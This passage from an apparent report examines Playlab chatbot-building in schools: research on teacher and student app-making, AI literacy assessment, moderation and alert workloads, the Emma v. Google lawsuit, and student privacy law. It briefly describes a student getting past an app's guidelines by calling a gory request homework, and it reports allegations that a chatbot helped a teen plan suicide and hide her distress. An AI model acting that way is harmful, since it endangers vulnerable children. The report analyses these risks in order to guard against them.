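*Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem among 27 middle school teachers from two states, who had much less training. Most of the researchers are at North Carolina State University, and they used their own chatbot builder rather than Playlab. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build and test a chatbot for science or computational thinking. The chatbots' behavior matched the teachers' rules in 70% of cases and their stated purpose in 59%.

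Either the teacher's wording or the model could cause such a mismatch. The tool gave teachers a simple way to investigate by showing two models' replies side by side. If both models make the same mistake, the instructions are the more likely cause. People building apps on Playlab can make a similar comparison by switching models, and a teacher who does this regularly would start to learn why her app goes wrong as well as how to fix it.

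### Three teenagers and a babyGPT

All these educators were doing what Kafai and colleagues call *creating with AI*. In *creating AI*, by contrast, students train the model themselves. The researchers' leading example is the "babyGPT" that three teenagers made to write Marvel screenplays.

*Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025) describes three students in a class of 35 ninth graders who spent 90 minutes a day for five days learning about language models. On the third day, the three argued over which films to include. They pasted scripts into a file and ran a program that split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first Iron Man script produced 30,000 tokens and the second only 15,000, so they kept adding films until they had 80,050. The school had blocked access to the software they needed to train a model, so researchers trained two versions for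 them, one for five minutes and one for an hour.

The next day the students read what the one-hour model produced from prompts such as "Make Captain America evil". They laughed at lines like "he was a radiation". They also noticed that nothing showed which character was speaking and that the story had no direction.

The babyGPT couldn't follow instructions because it had only learned to predict the next token from film scripts. Nobody had trained it further on examples of good answers, as companies do with ChatGPT. It treated "Make Captain America evil" as the start of a text to continue, and the teacher told the class that prompts were seeds for new text. Students on Playlab don't see a model before this further training, so they could easily assume that AI can follow instructions without it.

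Kafai and colleagues say that the three came to understand how training and the amount and quality of data affect a model's output. They also thought about ownership. One said they couldn't use the scripts because of copyright, and another wanted the characters' creators to get credit. The third imagined selling a brilliant script to Marvel and having to admit that it came from Marvel's own films.

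It is hard to tell how much of this came from building the model. One student warned that they would "need a lot of text for it to work", but the assignment had already set a minimum number of tokens. The teachers had also explained how data and training time affect a model before the class looked at any output. The students could clearly use these ideas, though a good lecture might have taught them as well.

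Three students are too few to prove much. The researchers chose this team because it had the most complete records, which probably favored students who showed up and filled in their worksheets. A random choice wouldn't have helped much either, because if only half of a large class understood the material, three students picked at random would all understand it about one time in eight. Everyone in the class had also taken at least a year of programming, unlike most students who might use Playlab.

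The 2026 study by Morales-Navarro and colleagues was larger and gave students a chance to improve their models. Sixteen teenagers at a science center made seven small models, which generated things like recipes, song lyrics and animal facts. After seeing the first output, the students changed their data and the researchers retrained the models overnight. The recipe team deleted gibberish from its data. Two students whose model generated graduation speeches removed relatives' names and other personal details, and another pair added 20 episodes of the children's cartoon *Bluey* to a collection that also included horror movies. Playlab's builders can't change a model's training data and retrain it.

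The researchers identified ten technical and ten ethical "pieces of understanding" in the students' conversations and work. They wanted to find the range of ideas, so they didn't count how many students held each one. On the first and last days, students arranged cards to show how they thought AI worked. Those arrangements could support a before-and-after comparison, but the published analysis instead covers what students said and did in the last three days.

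The workshop would also be hard to copy in a normal school. After four sessions in the spring, students worked four hours a day, and five adults ran the activities for 16 students. An eighth-grade teacher with 30 students and one class period would need a much simpler version.

### Why self-ratings aren't enough

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested schoolteachers' or students' knowledge of AI before and after they built an app, with a comparison group that didn't build one. The nearest studies either rely on self-reports or involve teaching people to use AI without having them build anything.

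*A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026) covers teachers who made learning tools in a workshop through "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software and AI writes the code. Before the workshop, the teachers had little practical knowledge of using AI in lessons. Afterward, they reported a better understanding of what AI can and can't do. Their reports may well be accurate, but people can overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it.

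A survey in Australia has the same weakness. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) surveyed 205 students at three government high schools before a one-off AI workshop and 163 afterward. It measured changes in how much students thought they knew and how confident they felt. The average could also have risen without anyone learning anything if the students missing from the second survey were mostly the ones who found AI boring or confusing.

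People's ratings of their own AI knowledge can differ widely from what they know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports only a low correlation between teachers' self-ratings and their measured knowledge. Some teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it.

One likely reason is that people rate their knowledge against how much they think there is to know, and a course can change that estimate. Suppose Ms. Rivera rates her knowledge of AI at 4 out of 5, then takes a course and discovers how much she hadn't heard of. She lowers her rating to 3, even though her score on a 20-question test rises from 8 to 13. In a survey of self-ratings, the course would look like a failure. A workshop in which every demonstration works could raise confidence without adding much knowledge.

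Self-ratings are still the right way to measure confidence, as *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues in a review of these measures. Confidence matters if nervous teachers are avoiding a tool that would help them, but measuring it can't replace a test of skill.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop that changed how middle schoolers used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The researchers recommend measuring what students do as well as what they report about themselves. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) reports that students in 11 secondary classrooms got better at writing prompts as they practiced on realistic scenarios with AI. Open-ended and true/false questions measured this skill better than multiple choice.

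Neither group of students built an app. If two hours of questioning a chatbot can improve how students use one, a seven-lesson unit on building apps should have to produce noticeably better results to justify the extra time.

### What teachers take from a one-day workshop

OpenAI's AI Skills Jams show how hard it is to judge a short workshop from participants' feedback. *Helping K–12 educators build practical AI skills* (OpenAI, 2026) announced these in-person events for more than 1,600 teachers, administrators and district leaders. It listed eight stops from July to September, none in North Carolina. Participants would work with OpenAI mentors on everyday tasks such as planning lessons and writing to parents.

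Of the 802 people who gave feedback, 92% left with tools they could reuse, though a "tool" may be as simple as a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Skills Jams and Education Plugins*, the format was meant to send everyone home with at least one workflow, prompt or classroom idea. Many participants made cards with an idea, a prompt and a note on how it helps. A prompt card might save a teacher an hour every week, but she can copy one without learning anything about AI.

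If 1,600 people attended, about half gave feedback, and only about 46% of attendees are known to have left with something reusable. People who enjoyed the day may have been more likely to respond. The true share is probably much higher, but the feedback can't establish it.

It also doesn't measure whether teachers were still using their prompts in October, or whether they could spot a bad reply or explain one. The rise in weekly AI use among the California educators doesn't measure these things either, only how often they used AI. The finding that 29% wanted more hands-on time, even though OpenAI had designed the events around hands-on work, is more useful for anyone planning a workshop.

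### What Playlab asks students to make

Playlab says its training develops "AI agency", which Gudenkauf's slides divide into AI literacy, "computational fluency" and "discernment". Computational fluency is the ability to design and build systems with technology, and discernment is the ability to evaluate an AI system's results and effects.

In the student curriculum, students choose their app's model, instructions and references, and decide what it should remember and what rules it needs. Tenkely imagines a class making an app that tells neighbors what they can recycle. Students would have to find the local rules, decide which sources to trust and check the app's answers. They would learn about recycling this way, but they would learn more about AI if the app gave them another town's rules and they had to work out whether a reference was missing, the search had failed or the model had relied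 on its general knowledge.

Her idea for a math app that helps someone without giving away the answer could be even better, because students would have to predict how another person might misunderstand the problem. They would also have a good reason to try to break their own rules.

Shorter activities leave less time for this. At a public school in Washington, D.C., students had a 30-minute introduction and then about an hour to build, according to Playlab's *Student Hackathon at Washington Leadership Academy*. They had been studying problems that the school's staff faced, but most made silly apps or apps about their own interests. Playlab argues that even the joke apps made students put their thinking into words, which is probably true and is good practice in writing instructions.

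Craig 'n' Dave's *Creating free bespoke AI tools in Playlab* gives students ten minutes to remix an app, change its prompt and see what happens. The main lesson is that even a tiny change can make the result totally different. But the result can also vary by chance, so students should run the original app five times first. If it writes five very different poems about breakfast, they can't tell whether a small edit caused the next poem to be different.

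Teachers don't need much training before they lead this work. In fall 2026, Playlab offered a free 75-minute introduction, followed by a 90-minute session on guiding students as they build. Teachers who want more can join a cohort for four more 90-minute sessions. The first two sessions take less than three hours and are enough for teachers to help a class make apps, but many teachers will struggle when a student asks why the same app gave two different answers.

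Playlab also gives classes the option to enter the Presidential AI Challenge. A competition can motivate students to finish and polish an app, but the finished app is weak evidence of what each of them learned. One student in a team of three may have done most of the work, and Playlab's AI-assisted builder may have written some of the instructions.

### How a school could test what students learned

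Schools don't have a good standard test of AI knowledge. Kafai and colleagues say that validated testing is "far behind where we need it to be". Researchers usually interview students about their projects, which takes too long for a whole class. Portfolios are more practical, but teachers need a clear way to grade them.

A useful assessment would have each student work alone on tasks, using AI only where a task required it. To test whether students can get better output, a teacher could give them an unfamiliar app with a fault and 15 minutes to fix it. Running each repaired app several times before grading it would reduce the effect of luck.

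To test judgment, she could show students 20 replies on a subject they already know well, ten of them with mistakes, and count both the faulty and the sound replies they flag. Suppose a student flags six faulty replies and two sound ones before the unit, then all ten faulty replies and eight sound ones afterward. The student catches more mistakes but has mostly learned to distrust everything. Subtracting the share of sound replies flagged from the share of faulty ones flagged gives 0.4 before the unit and 0.2 after it, so the student's judgment has become worse.

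Short written questions could test whether students can explain how AI works:

| Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|
| Two students send an app the same message and get different replies. Why? | The model picks its words partly by chance. |
| A student corrects an app's mistake. Will the app get it right for the next class? | Probably not. The correction doesn't retrain the model, so the builder should change the app. |
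| A builder deletes all the references. Can the app still answer questions about the Civil War? | Yes. The model learned from its training text, but it may get more details wrong. |
| An app has a rule against giving answers but gives one anyway. How can that happen? | The rule is text that the model usually follows. It doesn't block the reply. |
| A model that students trained on photos calls a can a bottle. What should they check first? | The photos, including whether the bottles and cans had different backgrounds. |

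Playlab's students could learn to answer the first four questions by building apps, if their teacher raised them. The last question would probably be easier for students who had trained a model.

Students should take the test before the unit, right afterward and again two months later, with different examples each time. A fair comparison would also need classes that spent the same number of hours on something else. Some could audit an existing chatbot and others could train a small model, with each class assigned its activity at random. If the app builders were the best at fixing apps but no better at the written questions, a school could keep Playlab for teaching clear instructions and use one of the other activities to teach how AI works.

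## Are student-facing apps safe and private enough?

Ms. Rivera built Lab Report Questions to discuss dissolving tablets, but an eighth grader can type anything into it. Most messages will be about the experiment, but over a year a few students will probably try to make the app describe something violent, and one might tell it something they haven't told any adult. Her district needs to know what happens to such a message, who sees it and how long it is stored.

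### Guidelines, moderation and alerts

Playlab's documentation describes several layers of protection. Every template comes with default guidelines on how the app should behave. Automated moderation checks each student message and model reply, and Playlab hides the harmful content it catches and alerts an administrator named by the school. The app's creator can also read the conversation logs, so Ms. Rivera could spot a worrying message that moderation missed if she had time to read all the logs.

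The default guidelines are the weakest layer because the model may fail to follow them. For example, a student may get a gory scene by claiming it is for an English assignment. A builder who rewrites the template could also delete a default guideline without realizing what it was for.

Moderation can work where a guideline fails because a separate program checks the messages. MIT's App Inventor, a tool that beginners use to build phone apps, uses a simple version of this. In the forum thread *Chatbot (Component , not extension) Extension*, a team member explains that MIT's server runs every prompt through OpenAI's moderation service and returns an error if the service flags it as harmful. A student can't get the model to answer a message that the server has blocked. However, the team member couldn't vouch for the service's accuracy.

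Having both layers helps a lot if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the model breaks its guidelines on one harmful request in 50, and moderation misses one harmful reply in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, a harmful reply will get through once in 1,000 such requests. In practice they will often be related, because slang or a fictional setting that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

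Moderation also covers only some kinds of harm, usually sexual content, violence, threats and signs of self-harm. A filter probably wouldn't flag Ms. Rivera's app for suggesting that students repeat the experiment at home with boiling water, and it wouldn't catch the app writing a student's conclusion. She can address those faults only through her instructions and tests.

### What the alerts ask of staff

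Suppose 1,000 students in a district each send ten messages a week, and ten of those 10,000 messages are harmful or show that a student is in trouble. Suppose also that moderation catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. These figures are invented, but harmless messages will far outnumber harmful ones in any ordinary school.

In an average week, the filter catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful messages. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, such as a student's remark that the tablet "died in 24 seconds". Only 9% of these roughly 109 flags are for harmful messages, even though the filter sounds very accurate.

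If a member of staff needs five minutes to open each flag, read the conversation around it and decide what to do, the flags take about nine hours a week. The district could make the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more:

| Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Flags per week | Share that are real | Staff time per week | Harmful messages missed in 36 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
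| 80% | 0.1% | 18 | 44% | 1.5 hours | 72 |
| 95% | 1% | 109 | 9% | 9 hours | 18 |
| 99% | 3% | 310 | 3% | 26 hours | 4 |

Whether the first row is as efficient as it looks depends on what was in the 72 messages. The workload in the last row would take up most of a full-time job, and a person who reads 300 false alarms a week may start to close them without much thought.

A second automated check could reduce false flags. If it kept 95% of the real flags from the middle row and dismissed 90% of the false ones, staff would get about 19 flags a week, nearly half of them real. But the system would miss roughly one message a week instead of one every two weeks. MagicSchool uses a language model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, as the judge in its moderation. Its representative, Rohlfs, told Anthropic that flagging the wrong things "creates noise, erodes trust, and risks missing a true concern". Anthropic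 was interviewing its own customer, but the arithmetic above supports the point.

Counting single messages doesn't show how often the filter misses a student in distress. Such a student may send dozens of messages, which gives the filter dozens of chances, but it may miss them all if the student uses words it doesn't recognize. Some students never send one alarming message. "I'm tired", "nobody would notice anyway" and "do I still have to hand this in?" are ordinary sentences that might worry a teacher who read them one after another.

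An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. Khan Academy sends Khanmigo's alerts to the class's primary teacher but not to co-teachers. Districts can also have administrators notified of severe cases. The administrators' emails clearly label serious issues, but teachers' alerts look the same whatever the severity. A teacher who has opened many alerts about swearing may therefore put off opening one about something serious.

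If a teacher leaves a student room open on MagicSchool, moderation keeps running overnight and sends alerts outside business hours, so an alert at 11 p.m. on a Saturday may sit unread until Monday. MagicSchool recommends a group email address for districts that want to manage its alerts like those from their other safety tools, which avoids having to update a list of names. Playlab's named administrator could be on leave or have changed jobs, so a district should use a shared address there too if Playlab allows it. The district should also decide in advance who will phone a student's family, send a test alert at the start of each term, and tell students that nobody watches the app around the clock.

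### The lawsuit over a school Chromebook in Charlotte

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), she had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with the company's AI tools on her school-issued Chromebook. The complaint calls her Emma. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), she was a seventh grader in Charlotte and was using AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature of Google Search.

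The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that Emma's school had blocked Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT, but that she could still use the AI in the search engine. The family's lawyers give the fullest account of the allegations in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). They say that Emma had no history of mental illness, that Google's chatbot convinced her she had several severe disorders, and that it helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. They also allege that Google withholds from schools and parents the kind of chat records it gives to adults with personal accounts.

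On March 17, the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". The lawyers say the alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still on the software's list. They say this former counselor warned the parents, while press reports say the warning came from the school. Emma's mother logged in to her account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened. Emma now goes to therapy every week.

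Google told the news agency AFP, whose report ran in The New Indian Express, that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and attempts to get around them. The parents' claims, which include defective design, negligence and failure to warn, are still allegations. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to a federal court in California.

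A second group of parents, from eight states, sued Google in a Texas federal court on December 1. They want the court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products and are not seeking money, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Google replied that schools control the technology in their classrooms. School administrators had complained that they couldn't turn off AI Mode, though Los Angeles disabled it on students' devices. In November, Google announced that students would lose access to its search engine unless their schools accepted the AI as well.

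Neither suit is about Playlab, and a lab report app is much narrower than a chatbot that will discuss anything. Ms. Rivera can also read her students' conversations, which Emma's parents say nobody at her school could do. But a student could use Playlab to build a chatbot that acts like a sympathetic friend and remembers what people tell it. A district could reasonably forbid apps of that kind, though even a well-moderated app doesn't protect a student who switches to a search engine.

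### Who answers for an app that a teacher wrote

When a district buys Khanmigo, one organization has written and tested the instructions and set up the alerts. On Playlab, Ms. Rivera writes the instructions, Playlab runs the moderation, and a different company supplies the model. If the app gave a student dangerous advice, any of the three might have contributed, and it isn't clear how a court would divide the blame.

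Playlab leaves much of the responsibility for safety and privacy to schools. In its guidelines, Playlab tells administrators to vet apps before a whole school adopts them, train staff and try out selected apps with small groups. Schools also have to obtain the right permissions and follow federal privacy law. This division of work is fair in one respect, since Playlab can't know what is suitable for every class. But the safety of a student-facing app then depends heavily on whether busy administrators vet it carefully.

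Vetting an app once isn't enough, because its creator can later change it for every class that uses it. A sensible rule would be for a second member of staff to test each student-facing app before its first use and after any change to its instructions, references or model, except spelling corrections. The reviewer should try difficult messages as well as ordinary ones, including one from a student who says they are being hurt at home. The app should respond to that message by directing the student to a named adult, and it should stop discussing schoolwork.

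Apps made by students need more care because Playlab lets creators read their apps' logs. If student creators can do this too, a 14-year-old could read classmates' conversations, possibly without their knowledge. A teacher should check who can see the logs before letting students try one another's apps. Until then, she could have them test the apps in pairs, on the creator's own screen, with invented messages.

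### Where a student's words go

Suppose an eighth grader named Maya pastes in her report with her full name at the top and adds, "Sorry it's short, my parents are splitting up and I was at my dad's." Playlab and the company that runs the model both receive her words, and Ms. Rivera can read them in the log.

Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Playlab may collect names, contact details, prompts, uploaded files, and technical information such as device type and time of use. Student data can include grades and school performance. Playlab says it doesn't sell personal information or show students other companies' advertisements, but it does share data with companies that help run its service.

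Playlab promises to remove personally identifiable information within 12 months unless it has a separate agreement with the user or their organization. The policy doesn't give a starting date for the 12 months. They could start when Maya writes the message, when the school year ends or when she closes her account, so a district should ask.

Model companies have their own retention periods. They often keep messages for a limited time, commonly up to about 30 days, to look for abuse, and some customers negotiate a shorter period or no retention. How long students' messages on Playlab are kept could therefore depend on which model Ms. Rivera picked. She is unlikely to have thought about this when she was looking for a model that could check averages. To address this, the district can allow only models from companies whose retention terms it has read.

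Playlab can also remove identifying details from data, keep the result indefinitely, and use it for research and to train educational AI models. It uses de-identified data to improve its own small models unless a school opts out. There is a decent case for allowing this, since a small model trained on real classroom conversations might give better feedback at a lower price, and Playlab promises not to try to identify anyone from the data.

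But free-form writing is hard to make anonymous. Software can delete "Maya" and still leave the separation, her dad's house and the experiment she was doing that week. Someone at her school might recognize her from those details. The risk is small for most lab reports and larger for a journal or counseling app. A cautious district could opt out of data use for student-facing apps and allow it for staff apps. It should decide before the first class logs in, because removing one student's words from a model after training is very difficult.

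The simplest protection is to collect less personal information. Ms. Rivera could add two sentences to her welcome message: "Delete your name before you paste in your report. I can read everything you write here." Some students would still overshare, but fewer would do it by accident.

### What FERPA and COPPA require

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education money. These schools generally need a parent's written consent before they disclose identifiable information from a student's education records. They can share records without consent with a vendor doing work that school staff would otherwise do. The school must directly control how the vendor uses and keeps the records, and the vendor can use them only for the agreed purpose. Most school software relies on this exception.

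Congress passed FERPA in 1974, and the law is awkward to apply to chatbots. Maya's conversation is probably an education record, because it is about her and Playlab keeps it for her school. In that case, her parents would have a right to see it, including the remark about their separation. But the act doesn't protect properly de-identified data, and it sets no fixed limit on how long a vendor may keep a conversation. Parents can't sue under it, but the federal government can withhold money from a school or bar a vendor from student records for at least five years.

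The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, has long accepted a school's consent in place of the parents' when the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. It left that practice out of its 2025 update to the COPPA rule.

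In another case, parents accuse Google of unlawfully collecting students' data through trackers in Chromebooks and its school software. Google argues that it had the schools' consent and didn't need the parents', and that COPPA overrides the parents' claims under state law, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). If courts reject the consent argument, districts will have to get permission from many more parents.

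The 2025 update also requires fuller notices. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, noted in a letter about Gemini and children that companies would have to explain how they intend to use a child's information, which third parties will receive it, and why. Parents of children on Playlab would benefit from such a notice, because few will guess that a message to Ms. Rivera's app also goes to the company that provides the AI model.

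COPPA may not bind Playlab, because it generally doesn't apply to nonprofits. Playlab says it follows the act anyway. A district that wants to rely on that statement should get that commitment in a contract.

### Children under 13

Playlab's documents on age requirements are hard to reconcile. Playlab says in its privacy policy that the service isn't directed to children under 13 and that it doesn't knowingly collect their personal information. Users aged 13 to 17 need a parent's or guardian's consent. Yet Playlab allows children under 13 to use the service when their school authorizes it, and recommends "additional guardrails and safety policies" for them in its guidelines for schools.

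The two positions might be compatible if younger children can't sign up on their own but a school can bring in a class. But if a teacher had arranged accounts for a fifth-grade class, it would be odd for Playlab to say it doesn't knowingly collect information from those children. Children of that age have probably used Playlab apps already, since Wayne Pang's writing chatbot in California was for sixth graders, who are mostly 11 or 12. The privacy policy may be out of date, as it is from January 2024 and the guidelines are from June 2026.

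A North Carolina district should ask Playlab for a written answer before any elementary or sixth-grade class takes part. It could also let younger children use an app only through their teacher, who types in the class's suggestions and shows the replies on a screen. Playlab would then have no account or individual messages for any child.

Most of Ms. Rivera's students are 13 or 14, so she needs consent from their parents. If 10% of the forms don't come back, 12 of her 120 students can't use the app. Those students need another way to get comments on a draft, and a checklist and a classmate would be enough.

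### Privacy agreements in North Carolina

A data privacy agreement is a contract that limits what a vendor may do with a district's student data. It can fill many of the gaps in federal law by setting a deletion date, requiring notice of a data breach and banning the use of student conversations to train models.

In May 2026, Playlab's *Student Data Privacy Agreements* listed no document for North Carolina. It listed a standard template for ten states (Massachusetts, Maine, Illinois, Missouri, New Hampshire, Ohio, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Virginia), a June 2024 agreement with New York City's public schools, and a California agreement, first signed with San Bernardino County, that includes a new annex on AI. The other documents were for colleges and for users in Europe.

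The list predates the launch of the North Carolina cohort by about five months, so the districts may have signed agreements since. If they haven't, the template that covers neighboring Tennessee and Virginia would be a reasonable start, and California's AI annex could cover matters that older contracts leave out. Lawyers would still have to adapt either one to North Carolina law. A 2016 state law already bars operators of school websites and apps from selling students' information or using it to target ads at them.

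Lab Report Questions can work without any link to the school's student records. If a district wants to connect Playlab to its records system, for example to create accounts automatically, it should first ask NCDPI which security checks and agreements the vendor needs, so that Ms. Rivera doesn't have to find out herself.

### State guidance and House Bill 301

North Carolina's AI guidance is advisory, and its screen-time guidelines were still a draft in May 2026. So Ms. Rivera's district has to decide which grades may use a chatbot, for how long, and with whose permission.

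State lawmakers have been working on firmer rules. The June 10 version of the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 301* (2026) would restrict children's use of social media and give schools duties on AI. Starting January 1, 2027, children under 14 could not have accounts on "addictive" social media platforms, and those aged 14 or 15 would need a parent's consent.

The teen social media ban approved by the North Carolina Senate almost certainly wouldn't apply to Playlab. To count as addictive under the bill, a platform must exist mainly for people to post content or view other people's, and at least 10% of its daily users under 16 must average two hours or more a day on it. It must also use an algorithm to choose content and have a feature such as infinite scrolling. Most chatbots would fall outside the definition for the same reasons. The Senate rejected an amendment by its minority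 leader, Sydney Batch, that would have restricted AI chatbots (Bass, 2026, *NC Senate OKs teen social media ban, Batch pushes to go further*).

The bill would require every district and charter school to adopt a policy on how students and staff may use AI. NCDPI would first write a model policy on topics including data privacy, acceptable use of chatbots and academic integrity. Local boards would have to review the model but could write a very different policy. The bill sets no minimum age for using a chatbot and doesn't require moderation or alerts, so a district could comply even if nobody reviews flagged conversations.

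The bill also sets requirements for computer science standards, reviews of AI tools and teacher training. The standards would cover privacy and "safety when interacting with AI or AI chatbots", which would give Ms. Rivera a reason to spend class time on where Maya's message goes. NCDPI would publish a list of all AI tools used in public schools. Parents would learn little about their child's app from an entry that just read "Playlab", but a list of individual apps would be out of date within days.

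King, in *NC bill blurs AI policy, social media rules*, supports teaching AI literacy but fears that state oversight could turn into "a de facto permission structure" that slows schools down. The bill tells NCDPI to draw up lists of qualified vendors and to encourage schools to use reviewed tools. It doesn't forbid unreviewed tools, but a nervous district might well treat such a list as the limit of what it can use. This would hurt small builders like Ms. Rivera more than MagicSchool. But few districts have the staff to examine every vendor's privacy terms, and having all 115 do it separately would be wasteful.

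The Senate passed the bill unanimously in June 2026, with changes that needed the House's agreement. *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation* (Taylor and Denning, 2026) reported broad support among legislators on June 24. The bill's status after that is unclear, so districts should check it before relying on the bill's dates. Under the June version, NCDPI's model policy would be due by December 31, 2026, and local policies by June 30, 2027. Playlab's first North Carolina students could therefore spend almost a whole school year building apps before their districts had to have a policy on using them.
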